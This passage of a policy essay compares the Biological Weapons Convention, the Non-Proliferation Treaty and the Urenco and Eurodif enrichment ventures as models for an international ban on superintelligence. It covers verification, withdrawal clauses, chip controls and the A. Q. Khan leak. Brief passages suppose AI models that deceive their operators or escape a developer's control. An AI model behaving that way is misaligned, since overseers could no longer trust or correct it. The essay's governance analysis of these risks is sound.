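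The moral norm helps to explain why members stayed. UNODA credits the convention with establishing a strong norm against biological weapons, and no government today claims a right to have them. But the norm has influenced what governments say more than what some of them do. If the Soviet Union had withdrawn, it would have had to cite extraordinary events and would have alerted every other government to its plans. Staying carried little risk, because nobody could inspect its laboratories. Any member that cheated therefore had a strong reason to stay, and members that complied had no reason to leave either. With inspections, a cheating government would have had to choose between risking exposure and leaving openly, so the treaty might have lost members but protected the rest better.

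Scharre thinks that fear of retaliation in kind restrains states more than treaties do. In the Second World War, Germany and Japan used poison gas only against people who could not use it against them. This explanation fits the BWC less well. After 1969 the United States could no longer answer a germ attack with germs, and it kept to the ban for decades, even after it learned that the Soviet Union had not.

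The treaty's broad allowance for civilian biology probably did more to preserve it. Drug companies and universities never had to choose between the ban and their work, so they had no reason to lobby against it, and the biotechnology industry grew up with hardly any interference from the BWC. The United States' rejection of the protocol in 2001 supports this explanation, because the protocol would have placed real burdens on companies and defence laboratories for the first time.

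Guthrie makes the best case for the treaty's record. He accepts that it lacks institutions and verification, but points out that biological weapons have not become widespread, though many commentators expected them to, and he gives the BWC a major share of the credit. Nobody can say how large that share is, because there is no comparable world without the treaty. The weapons' drawbacks would have deterred many states anyway.

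The convention's 51 years in force are also weaker evidence of durability than they look. A treaty with a 1% yearly risk of dissolution would have a 60% chance of lasting that long, but one with a 5.7% yearly risk would still have a 5% chance. One long-lived treaty cannot rule out a fairly high yearly risk, especially if people study it because it lasted.

### Is defensive research a path to weapons?

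Article I permits "protective" work, so states may prepare defences against a germ attack, and some of this preparation resembles a weapons programme. For example, scientists may need to spray a germ into the air inside a sealed chamber to test a sensor or a vaccine, and analysts may build a germ factory to find out whether terrorists could do so.

The New York Times reported in September 2001 that American agencies had secretly done work of this kind. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy, and was planning to make a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had engineered. Officials said the work was defensive and therefore legal. Critics replied that Article I makes no exception for defence when it bans delivery devices, and that Washington would have condemned the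 same projects in another country. The officials could answer that the article bans devices "designed" for hostile use, in which case legality again depends on intentions.

There is a good case for allowing defensive research. A state with effective vaccines and sensors can stay in the treaty without being helpless if another member cheats. Good defences also make cheating less rewarding. A ban on all work with dangerous germs would also leave doctors unprepared for natural outbreaks.

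The first argument against secret defensive work is that it adds to other governments' suspicions. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation of 1969 was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them abandoned or converted to other uses. A government that believes its rival is cheating may start a weapons programme of its own.

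Defensive programmes also train people who could misuse their skills. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He died before he could stand trial. A panel of the National Academies later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

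Accusations of this kind are still common. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States was violating the convention through a network of more than 300 laboratories worldwide, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026). He offered no documentary evidence. The lack of agreed inspections also harms innocent states, because they cannot use an inspection to show that they are complying.

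Under a ban on superintelligence, the equivalent dispute would be over safety research. Scientists might ask to train a dangerous model to learn how such models deceive their operators, or how to detect one that a cheating state had built. A rival government would see a laboratory with many chips, excellent staff and an exemption from the ban. Publishing the results might reassure that government, but could also teach others how to build the model. This problem is one argument for a jointly supervised laboratory, where foreign scientists on the staff could see what their colleagues were doing.

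### If the banned technology were superintelligence

Nixon's reasons for giving up germ weapons could apply to superintelligence. A government that believes it could not control such a system would see building one as useless as well as dangerous, and would give up little by accepting a ban. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, this belief affects whether states prefer to pause more than any other factor. But in 1969 American officials had decades of experiments to draw on, and a nuclear arsenal if they gave up germ weapons. Governments deciding about superintelligence would have to rely much more on theory. One of them might conclude that its scientists could control the system, much as Soviet leaders concluded that germ weapons were worth having.

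The largest difference between the two cases is in how a ban would affect civilian uses. The BWC forbids a weapon but leaves medicine and farming alone. A superintelligent system that could design drugs could probably also plan a war, so a treaty could not separate the two uses by banning one kind of machine. A ban on hostile purposes would not address the danger that worries most supporters of a halt, because a developer with peaceful aims could still lose control. The treaty would have to forbid the capability for any purpose. The BWC probably stayed in force mainly because it spared civilian uses. A ban on superintelligence would sacrifice them, and the sacrifice would grow as AI became more useful.

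Violations of an AI ban would be easier to detect than violations of the BWC. Anyone with a sample of a germ can grow more of it in equipment that breweries and vaccine makers also use. Training a frontier model requires specialised chips, which are bulky and leave a trail of sales records, like the nutrient mixture that Iraq imported. An AI inspectorate that tracked these chips would start with an advantage that the BWC's members never had, though that advantage would gradually shrink as better training methods reduced the number of chips needed.

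It would also have to work much faster. The Soviet violation went on for years without causing a catastrophe because the Soviet Union never used its germ weapons in a war, and probably had little to gain from using them against countries with nuclear weapons. Other governments therefore had time to find out and respond. A secret superintelligence project might become irreversible as soon as it succeeded. In the earlier example, a state with 5,000 hidden chips needed about 19 months to train the forbidden model, roughly a ninth of the fourteen and a half years before Pasechnik defected.

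If a single successful violation would end a ban, how long the ban lasts depends heavily on how many states could commit one. Suppose ten states have the chips and expertise to build a superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance every year of secretly doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6% each year, and the ban has a half-life of about seven years. With only two such states, the half-life would be about 34 years. The BWC has outlasted violations by several of its members, but a superintelligence ban might have to prevent every violation. Tight control of chips would help by making cheating easier to detect and by limiting how many states could attempt it.

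## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, a ban with a civilian outlet

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves civilian biology almost untouched. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, goes further by giving its members a right to civilian nuclear technology. Most of them renounce nuclear weapons, but they may build reactors and even enrich uranium if international inspectors can check what happens to the material. The NPT is therefore a ban with a supervised civilian outlet. It is not a joint project, because each state owns its own plants. The American consultants of 1946 had rejected a very similar arrangement as unworkable.

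The treaty now has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In 56 years, only North Korea has announced that it was leaving.

### The bargain of 1968

The NPT divides its members into two classes. Article IX defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Under Article I, these five promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or acquire any. The reason given in the preamble is that the spread of these weapons "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

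Article III requires the non-nuclear members to accept safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors compare these reports with plant records, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. They aim to detect whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing, which the IAEA puts at about 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Article III also forbids members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless the material comes under safeguards.

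Article IV provides the civilian outlet by recognising an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and promising members the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. It does not exclude enriching uranium or separating plutonium, the two steps that bring a state closest to a bomb. Article V also promised members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, but no member has ever claimed them.

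Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. *The NPT after New York*, from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, points out that the article sets no timetable or method for disarming. The five can therefore modernise their arsenals and still claim to comply. Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawal clause in the later Biological Weapons Convention is almost identical.

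The NPT contains no penalties. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, finds this striking because the treaty's members face severe enforcement problems. In a conference paper, she argues that states sometimes leave punishment out of a text on purpose, to keep flexibility or to accommodate very different members, and that everyone understands that punishment is possible (Koremenos 2011). The IAEA's board can report a violator to the UN Security Council, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto action there. In 1946, Bernard Baruch had wanted to abolish that veto for nuclear violations.

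### Twenty-five years, then no end date

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty, and their identical drafts of August 1967 had no end date. Italy and West Germany, among others, objected. They could not know whether inspections would burden their nuclear industries more than those of their competitors, whether the United States would still protect them decades later, or whether the five nuclear-weapon states would ever disarm. The negotiators compromised on a term of 25 years, after which a conference would decide, by a majority of the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods.

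*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) uses the NPT to test a formal model of such trial periods. In the model, states know that an agreement will produce gains but are unsure how those gains will be divided until they have lived under it. The greater this uncertainty, the more they want a limited term followed by renegotiation.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60% chance that a treaty will benefit it by 10 units a year and a 40% chance that the treaty will harm it by 20. On average it expects to lose 2 units a year, or 100 over fifty years, so it will refuse a permanent treaty. If it is offered a ten-year trial instead, it expects to lose 20 units during the trial, but if the treaty turns out well it will renew for another forty years and gain 400. Since there is a 60% chance of that, the government expects to gain 220 units on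 average (240 minus 20), and it signs.

The example assumes that ten years are enough to find out, but variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause can prevent this. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* calls this variation "noise". If there is so much noise that the government knows no more after ten years than at the start, it still expects to lose 2 units a year and has no reason to renew. The trial is then worth nothing, so the government would not sign in the first place.

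In the random sample of international agreements that Koremenos analyses in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the typical agreement has a finite duration. Over 80% of economic agreements have one, compared with just over half of environmental agreements. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) disputes the claim that more durable agreements signal stronger commitment. An indefinite treaty that members can leave on three months' notice may bind them less than a five-year treaty with no exit.

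The NPT's 25-year trial period ended at a conference in New York in the spring of 1995, where members extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote. The extension was part of a package in which the nuclear-weapon states agreed to tougher reviews every five years and to disarmament principles that included finishing a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. The conference also passed a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to America's Best History, a website that reproduces the decision. Over those 25 years, members had learned that the treaty did not cripple civilian industry, and they had seen South Africa dismantle its bombs and join.

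But the non-nuclear states gave up their main leverage in 1995, which was the threat to renew the treaty for only a short period. After that, an unhappy member could only complain or leave. Diplomats finished negotiating the test ban on time, but it has never entered into force, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Members agreed on 13 disarmament steps in 2000 and a 64-point action plan in 2010, as Gaillot (2026) recounts in *Is the NPT too big to fail?*, but the nuclear-weapon states left many of these undone. At the 2026 conference, delegates removed an early draft's statement that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons.

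An AI agreement would raise the same uncertainty about how the gains would be divided. A government could not know in advance whether a ban would freeze a rival's lead, or whether inspectors would steal its companies' secrets. Koremenos's model therefore supports a trial period, which might also bring in states that would reject a permanent ban. But noise would be a problem. If AI progress slowed during the trial, the parties might not be able to tell whether the cause was the ban, a chip shortage or a scientific dead end.

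The model also leaves out what would happen if the trial ended badly. Members of a lapsed trade agreement lose some trade, but the lapse of a ban on superintelligence would free every developer at once, on a date they had known for years and could have stockpiled chips for. Each renewal would also add a risk. A ban with a 2% chance of dissolving each year has a 36% chance of lasting fifty years. If it also had to be renewed every ten years, with a 10% chance of failure each time, its chance of lasting fifty years would fall to 24%.

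The treaty's drafters partly solved this problem in 1968 by letting the 1995 conference decide how long to extend the treaty, but not whether to end it. An AI treaty could similarly schedule a renegotiation of its limits, its inspections and the shares in any joint project, while the ban continued by default. Governments that feared being locked into the ban would find this less attractive than an expiry date, but they would keep some of the leverage that the non-nuclear states lost in 1995.

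### India, Iraq and North Korea

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s and that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. No inspectors monitored the reactor. India had refused to join the NPT, so it did not break the treaty. The looser practice that came before the treaty, in which exporters shared technology in exchange for a promise, had failed. The main suppliers responded by forming a group to coordinate their export rules.

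Iraq, a member of the treaty, bought nuclear technology from France, Italy and Brazil from 1975 to 1981, according to a Rising Powers Initiative summary of *Atomic Assistance*, a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann. The largest purchase was the French reactor Osirak, which was under safeguards when Israel bombed it in June 1981. Iraq then greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium. It put much of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a method that the United States had used at Oak Ridge in the Second World War and later described in public documents because it seemed obsolete.

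IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre about twice a year throughout the 1980s and found nothing wrong with the material Iraq had declared. They had little practical means of looking elsewhere, and some of Iraq's secret weapons work took place in other buildings at the same centre. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, hoping to make one bomb before the inspectors noticed. War interrupted this work in January 1991. Inspectors with much stronger powers uncovered the programme that summer.

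The consultants of 1946 had warned that inspectors who did no development work might miss a new route to the bomb, and in Iraq inspectors missed even a known one. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and take samples, and most members have since accepted it. The protocol is voluntary, so a state that plans to cheat can decline it.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, at Moscow's urging and in the hope of Soviet power reactors that never arrived. It delayed inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon found that its plutonium did not match its declarations, and when they asked to see two more sites, North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal. It suspended the notice in June 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States offered it two power reactors and fuel oil if it froze its plutonium production.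 The freeze lasted about eight years, until the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium, and the two reactors were never finished.

In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, on the grounds that it had served 89 days of its notice ten years earlier. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal itself. North Korea let inspectors return for a time, but expelled them again in 2009 and has not readmitted them, according to The Straits Times' *What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?*

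North Korea had acquired reactors, plutonium and trained staff while it was a member, and could leave once they were more useful to it than membership. Three months' notice gave other states little protection, because North Korea had already done most of the preparation. The equivalent in a joint AI project would be a member that trained its researchers in the project, copied its methods and then gave notice. In the earlier example of a seized project, finishing a forbidden training run took 29 days, so a departing member could finish one before a three-month notice period expired.

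### Does civilian help spread the bomb?

Three cases are too few to show whether civilian nuclear aid usually makes weapons more likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) tested this with a new data set of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It used regressions to compare countries that received more and less aid, controlling for factors such as wealth and military rivalry. Countries that received aid were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that aid trains engineers and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper to build and more tempting in a crisis.

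Nicholas Miller reached a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries that had power reactors, or were building them, were not significantly more likely than other countries to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller accepts that energy programmes increase a country's technical capacity, but he argues that they also attract foreign attention, which makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and that they depend on cooperation other states can threaten to withdraw. In the mid-1970s, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium after the United States threatened the two countries' civilian nuclear cooperation and wider alliance.

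These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counts agreements, including those for research reactors and training, while Miller counts power programmes. India got its plutonium from a research reactor, and North Korea got its from a small reactor it built itself. A commercial power station depends on foreign fuel and spare parts, and its owner loses electricity if those supplies stop.

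The risk can also rise several times over and still be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country without aid has a 0.2% chance each year of starting a weapons programme, and a country with aid has a 0.6% chance. Aid triples the risk, which a study like Fuhrmann's could detect. Yet after thirty years, 83% of the countries with aid would have no weapons programme, compared with 94% of those without it, so civilian programmes would still rarely lead to weapons.

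One objection to Fuhrmann's result is that countries that already want a bomb may seek civilian aid as cover. Regressions can control for known rivalries but not for a leader's private intentions. In Miller's study, a real but moderate effect could fail to reach statistical significance because so few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons.

In an AI agreement, what the civilian outlet provides matters more than whether there is one. A joint project could let its members' companies and hospitals use its models over a network, while keeping the chips, training methods and model parameters in guarded sites. Members would then depend on a service that others could cut off, much as power stations depend on imported fuel. If the project instead gave each member its own data centre and staff trained in frontier methods, it would look more like the aid that Fuhrmann warns about. States would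 probably press for their own data centres and trained staff, since few governments like to depend on a service their rivals control.

### Why nine states have the bomb and not thirty

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) puts the current number at nine: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Israel had probably built its first weapons before the treaty took effect in 1970, so the net increase since then is three. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads they inherited.

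Countries held back from building nuclear weapons mostly for reasons other than the NPT, although NTI's *Risky Business* credits the treaty and the arrangements around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Kennedy's figure was a warning about how many countries might be able to build a bomb, and many of them never wanted one. West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. Taiwan was a member of the NPT in the 1980s and still did secret weapons work, which ended in 1988 after a senior scientist defected and the United States insisted that Taiwan shut down a reactor. A nuclear arsenal is also expensive, and may provoke a neighbour to build one.

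These causes are hard to separate because states that did not want weapons were the most willing to join. A simple comparison between members and non-members would make the treaty look effective even if it had no effect. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The treaty probably also made the other causes more effective. Safeguards gave the United States evidence to use against its allies, and exporters had a common rule for refusing a sale. A government that chose restraint could be more confident that its neighbours would do the same.

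This record is much better than the consultants of 1946 expected, since most members with national nuclear plants never tried to build a bomb. The consultants were right that inspection has limits, as Iraq showed. Inspectors or foreign governments have reported secret weapons-related work by at least five members (Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Syria and Iran), or roughly one case every eleven years. Syria and Iran deny it. Of the five, only North Korea built a bomb.

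### The treaty in 2026

The NPT's members met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026 to review the treaty, and for the third time in a row they failed to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft to the members. The 2015 conference had collapsed over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

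The draft was already weak because the five nuclear-weapon states had forced the removal of language calling on them to begin disarmament negotiations, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) reports that divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses remained in November. None of this changes any state's legal obligations, and the next review is not due until 2031.

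New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Chatham House notes that the two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years. On-site inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it said it would respect the limits. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the parties used in 2021. Keeping legal limits after that required a new agreement, and relations were very bad by 2026. The NPT could outlast a similar breakdown in relations because it needs no renewal.

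Iran may become the second member to leave. A group of 130 lawmakers has called for withdrawal under Article X, according to Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*. They argue that Iran never received the benefits promised in Article IV, that safeguards did not protect its plants from attack, and that inspections helped its enemies identify targets. In November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026). The supreme leader would make the final decision.

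Russia's position is ambiguous. Dmitry Medvedev of its Security Council has argued that a state that leaves the NPT no longer has a legal duty not to build nuclear weapons, according to TASS's *Withdrawal from NPT relieves countries of non-proliferation obligations, says Medvedev*. But the Kremlin does not want Iran to leave, according to Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*. BASIC, a British research group, names South Korea and Saudi Arabia as states that might keep open the option of building a bomb. It argues that the nuclear-weapon states' neglect of disarmament damages the treaty's authority more than any single crisis.

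The lawmakers' complaints show how an outlet can stop giving a member a reason to stay. A stake keeps a member from leaving only while the member believes that it will receive its share and that cooperating will not expose it to attack. A joint AI project would concentrate chips at known sites and give foreign inspectors detailed knowledge of them. A member that feared an attack on those sites might decide that secrecy was safer.

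### Is nonproliferation the wrong model for AI?

Critics of the nuclear comparison point out that AI is a general-purpose technology. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that it resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon. Governments could renounce nuclear weapons and keep their reactors, but the same AI model may serve both civilian and hostile purposes. A thief who steals a bomb's design still has to obtain plutonium, but one who copies a trained model can run it on other people's chips.

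The NPT also has a different aim from a ban on superintelligence. It slows the spread of nuclear weapons to new states while five members keep theirs, and it did not stop those five from building tens of thousands more. The first superintelligent system may be the most dangerous, and the leading AI powers are the states most likely to build it. A treaty that exempted them, as the NPT exempted the five, would restrain only the states less likely to build it.

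Supporters of an AI treaty can accept both points and still borrow the NPT's methods. They can reject the exemption and apply safeguards to the leading states first. They could also limit only the largest training runs and leave ordinary models alone, so they would not have to treat all AI as a weapon. How to build a simple bomb has been widely known for decades, so inspectors have relied on controlling plutonium and enriched uranium. Advanced chips could be controlled in the same way, because few companies can make them. Exporters could refuse to sell large numbers of chips to any buyer that did not accept inspections, as Article III requires for nuclear equipment.

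This reply is persuasive for the early years of an agreement but less so later. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, and the IAEA has used its figure of 8 kilograms for decades, but the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve. If the amount of plutonium needed fell too, halving every year, inspectors who began by looking for 8 kilograms would be looking for about 8 grams ten years later.

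## Urenco and Eurodif, two shared uranium enrichment ventures

Most NPT members that enrich uranium do so in national plants. In the early 1970s, two groups of states instead paid for enrichment together, in ventures called Urenco and Eurodif. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 3.5% for most power stations or about 93% for a bomb, and the same machines can produce either level. Enriching uranium to power-station level takes six-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb level, according to the IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a study by an international group of experts.

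The experts thought that enough enrichment machines to produce the enriched uranium for one bomb would fit in a large conference room, and that an existing plant might produce that much in only a few months. Urenco and Eurodif are therefore a test of whether states can share a dangerous technology without spreading it.

### Urenco's three owners

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971. All three had been developing gas centrifuges, cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move towards the wall. Each could have fuelled its power stations alone, but not at a competitive cost. The governments also believed that joint management would keep the technology from spreading. A plant on German soil was politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was built in the Netherlands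 and run by an international team.

The Urenco treaty, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), gives each state, or the companies it nominates, a right to an equal interest. A Joint Committee with one representative from each government decides unanimously, so any of the three can block an export of technology, a change of ownership or the site of a major plant. The parties may not run centrifuges commercially outside the venture. They also promise that the technology will not help any non-nuclear state to get a bomb.

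After the first ten years, a party can leave on one year's notice, but the rules on secrecy, safeguards and peaceful use continue to apply. This is stricter than the NPT, which requires three months' notice and has no rules on what a former member may do with its plants.

No party has withdrawn from the treaty, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Collaboration in the development and exploitation of the gas centrifuge process*). The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and the German utilities E.ON and RWE share the rest, according to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2013), an American think tank, reported that Urenco had nearly 30% of the world enrichment market by the end of 2012.

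Urenco has lasted partly because it is profitable and partly because leaving would mean losing shared capabilities. Since 1993 it has designed its plants in Britain, made its centrifuges in the Netherlands and done its research in Germany. A country that left could keep its existing plant running but would have trouble building new centrifuges.

The partners were less united before then. In 1974 they agreed to let each country keep developing its own centrifuge, because none wanted to write off what it had already spent. They then replaced equal investment with a formula that gave the host country two-thirds of each plant, and later 90%. Through the 1980s Urenco was in practice three national companies in partnership. The treaty survived partly because it allowed this, so the plants have been truly joint for less time than the treaty has existed.

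The partners now face a dispute over military use. On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that Britain had asked it to help re-establish a supply of fuel for military reactors, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026). British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The treaty bars the joint plants from making such uranium for weapons, but it does not mention submarine fuel or stop Britain from building a separate military plant. The partners could still refuse to supply the centrifuges. But the Dutch foreign minister told parliament the same day that Urenco was obliged to cooperate, and the panel expects the project to go ahead. A joint AI project with an equally narrow prohibition might leave a powerful member free to use the shared technology for military purposes.

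### How A. Q. Khan obtained the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that subcontracted for Urenco, in 1972. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021) summarises a British government file on what followed. Through a misunderstanding, Khan worked on secret Urenco documents although he was cleared only up to "restricted". The Joint Committee had to approve any employee from outside the three countries, but the responsible security officer never told it about Khan. Khan took documents home to translate with his wife's help, and staff at Almelo saw him in the production area with a writing pad.

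In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services, according to a chronology by the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Late that year, Urenco's Dutch partner asked Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the designs for 16 days.

A purely Dutch programme with the same security might also have lost its secrets to Khan, but he probably would not have found the German designs there. They were in the Netherlands, and needed translating, because the partners were sharing their work. This sharing meant that poor security at one partner could expose the others' secrets.

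Accounts differ on when the Dutch became suspicious of Khan. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they began watching him soon after he started work, but the British file records no grounds for suspicion before 1975. FDO moved him off the centrifuge project that year, and he left for Pakistan before the year ended. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economics minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. In January 1980 a British member of parliament asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the breach, according to Hansard (1980), the parliamentary record. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction on procedural grounds.

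### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

Pakistan started buying centrifuge parts in August 1975. A Dutch company sold it 6,200 steel tubes in 1976, reportedly without an export licence, according to an American cable in the National Security Archive. Khan kept visiting the Netherlands and asking former colleagues for information. The enrichment plant Pakistan built at Kahuta, near Islamabad, was producing weapons-grade uranium by the mid-1980s. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

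Khan and his suppliers then sold what they had learned. Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reports a secret Dutch finding that Khan could have collected everything FDO knew about centrifuges. Iran received its first centrifuge drawings and parts in 1987, North Korea received help in the 1990s, and Libya started buying in 1997. Inspectors exposed much of this trade in 2003. In November Iran conceded that middlemen had supplied it, and after Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December, inspectors there saw two types of centrifuge clearly based on Urenco's designs (Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*). Khan confessed in 2004 to selling secrets to all three countries. North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant in 2010.

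The leak thus contributed to three of the five secret programmes by NPT members described earlier. Its full extent became public only with the inspections of 2003, 29 years after Khan spent 16 days with the German designs. The Treaty of Almelo was in force throughout that time, and the company was selling fuel. The treaty was impaired because its parties had failed to keep the technology from helping a non-nuclear state make weapons.

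Urenco helped restrain its own members, however. West Germany and the Netherlands, the two partners without nuclear weapons, never used the centrifuges to make any, though their alliance with the United States also gave them reasons to hold back.

### Eurodif and Iran's money

Eurodif, founded in 1973, built a single enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Its foreign partners paid for part of the plant and received a share of the fuel. France alone ran the plant and knew how to make the porous barriers that separated the uranium.

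Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the plant in 1974, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. In 1975 Iran took over the 10% share that Sweden had given up. It held this share through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with France, and was entitled to 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment.

After the revolution, Iran's new government announced in June 1979 that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium, according to a summary of the court case *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*. Iran demanded its loan back with interest, and French companies demanded compensation for cancelled contracts. The two governments eventually agreed to arbitration and a partial repayment of $330 million (MEES's *Financial and Banking News*, 1987). They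 were about to settle in July 1991 when Iran unexpectedly asked for enriched uranium as well. French newspapers reported that the French government refused, and that Iran had no working nuclear power station to use it in (Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*).

At the end of 1991 the parties settled on $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices had nearly tripled since 1974, so the settlement was worth less in real terms than the original loan. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but had no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium, according to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007). By 2007 UN sanctions had also blocked its dividends. Eurodif never delivered fuel to Iran.

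### Does a stake without access bind a member?

Iran's share in Eurodif did not stop it from seeking its own enrichment technology. The revolutionary government did not want nuclear power at first, so a share of the reactor fuel gave it no reason to stay. By the time it changed its mind, France would not supply the fuel. Iran bought its first centrifuge designs in 1987, while it was still a shareholder.

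Iran has since used the episode to argue that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. Arms Control Today suggests that this history may explain Iran's reluctance to accept Russia's offer of a share in a joint plant in Russia. Iran's complaint is somewhat one-sided, since it cancelled the contract first. But Eurodif operated under French law alone, and Iran had no vote like the one each government has on Urenco's Joint Committee. A member whose benefits depend entirely on the host's goodwill may reasonably doubt that they will last.

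Belgium, Italy and Spain had better relations with France, and none of them went on to build its own commercial enrichment plant. But all three were also on good terms with the United States and might have gone without enrichment plants anyway. The arrangement still became a burden for Italy, which had taken a 23% share of production, then built fewer reactors than planned but had to accept and pay for the fuel regardless.

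The lack of access protected the technology. Iran was a part owner of Eurodif for decades and apparently learned nothing from it about enriching uranium. Iran's centrifuges were based on designs from Urenco, in which it held no stake.

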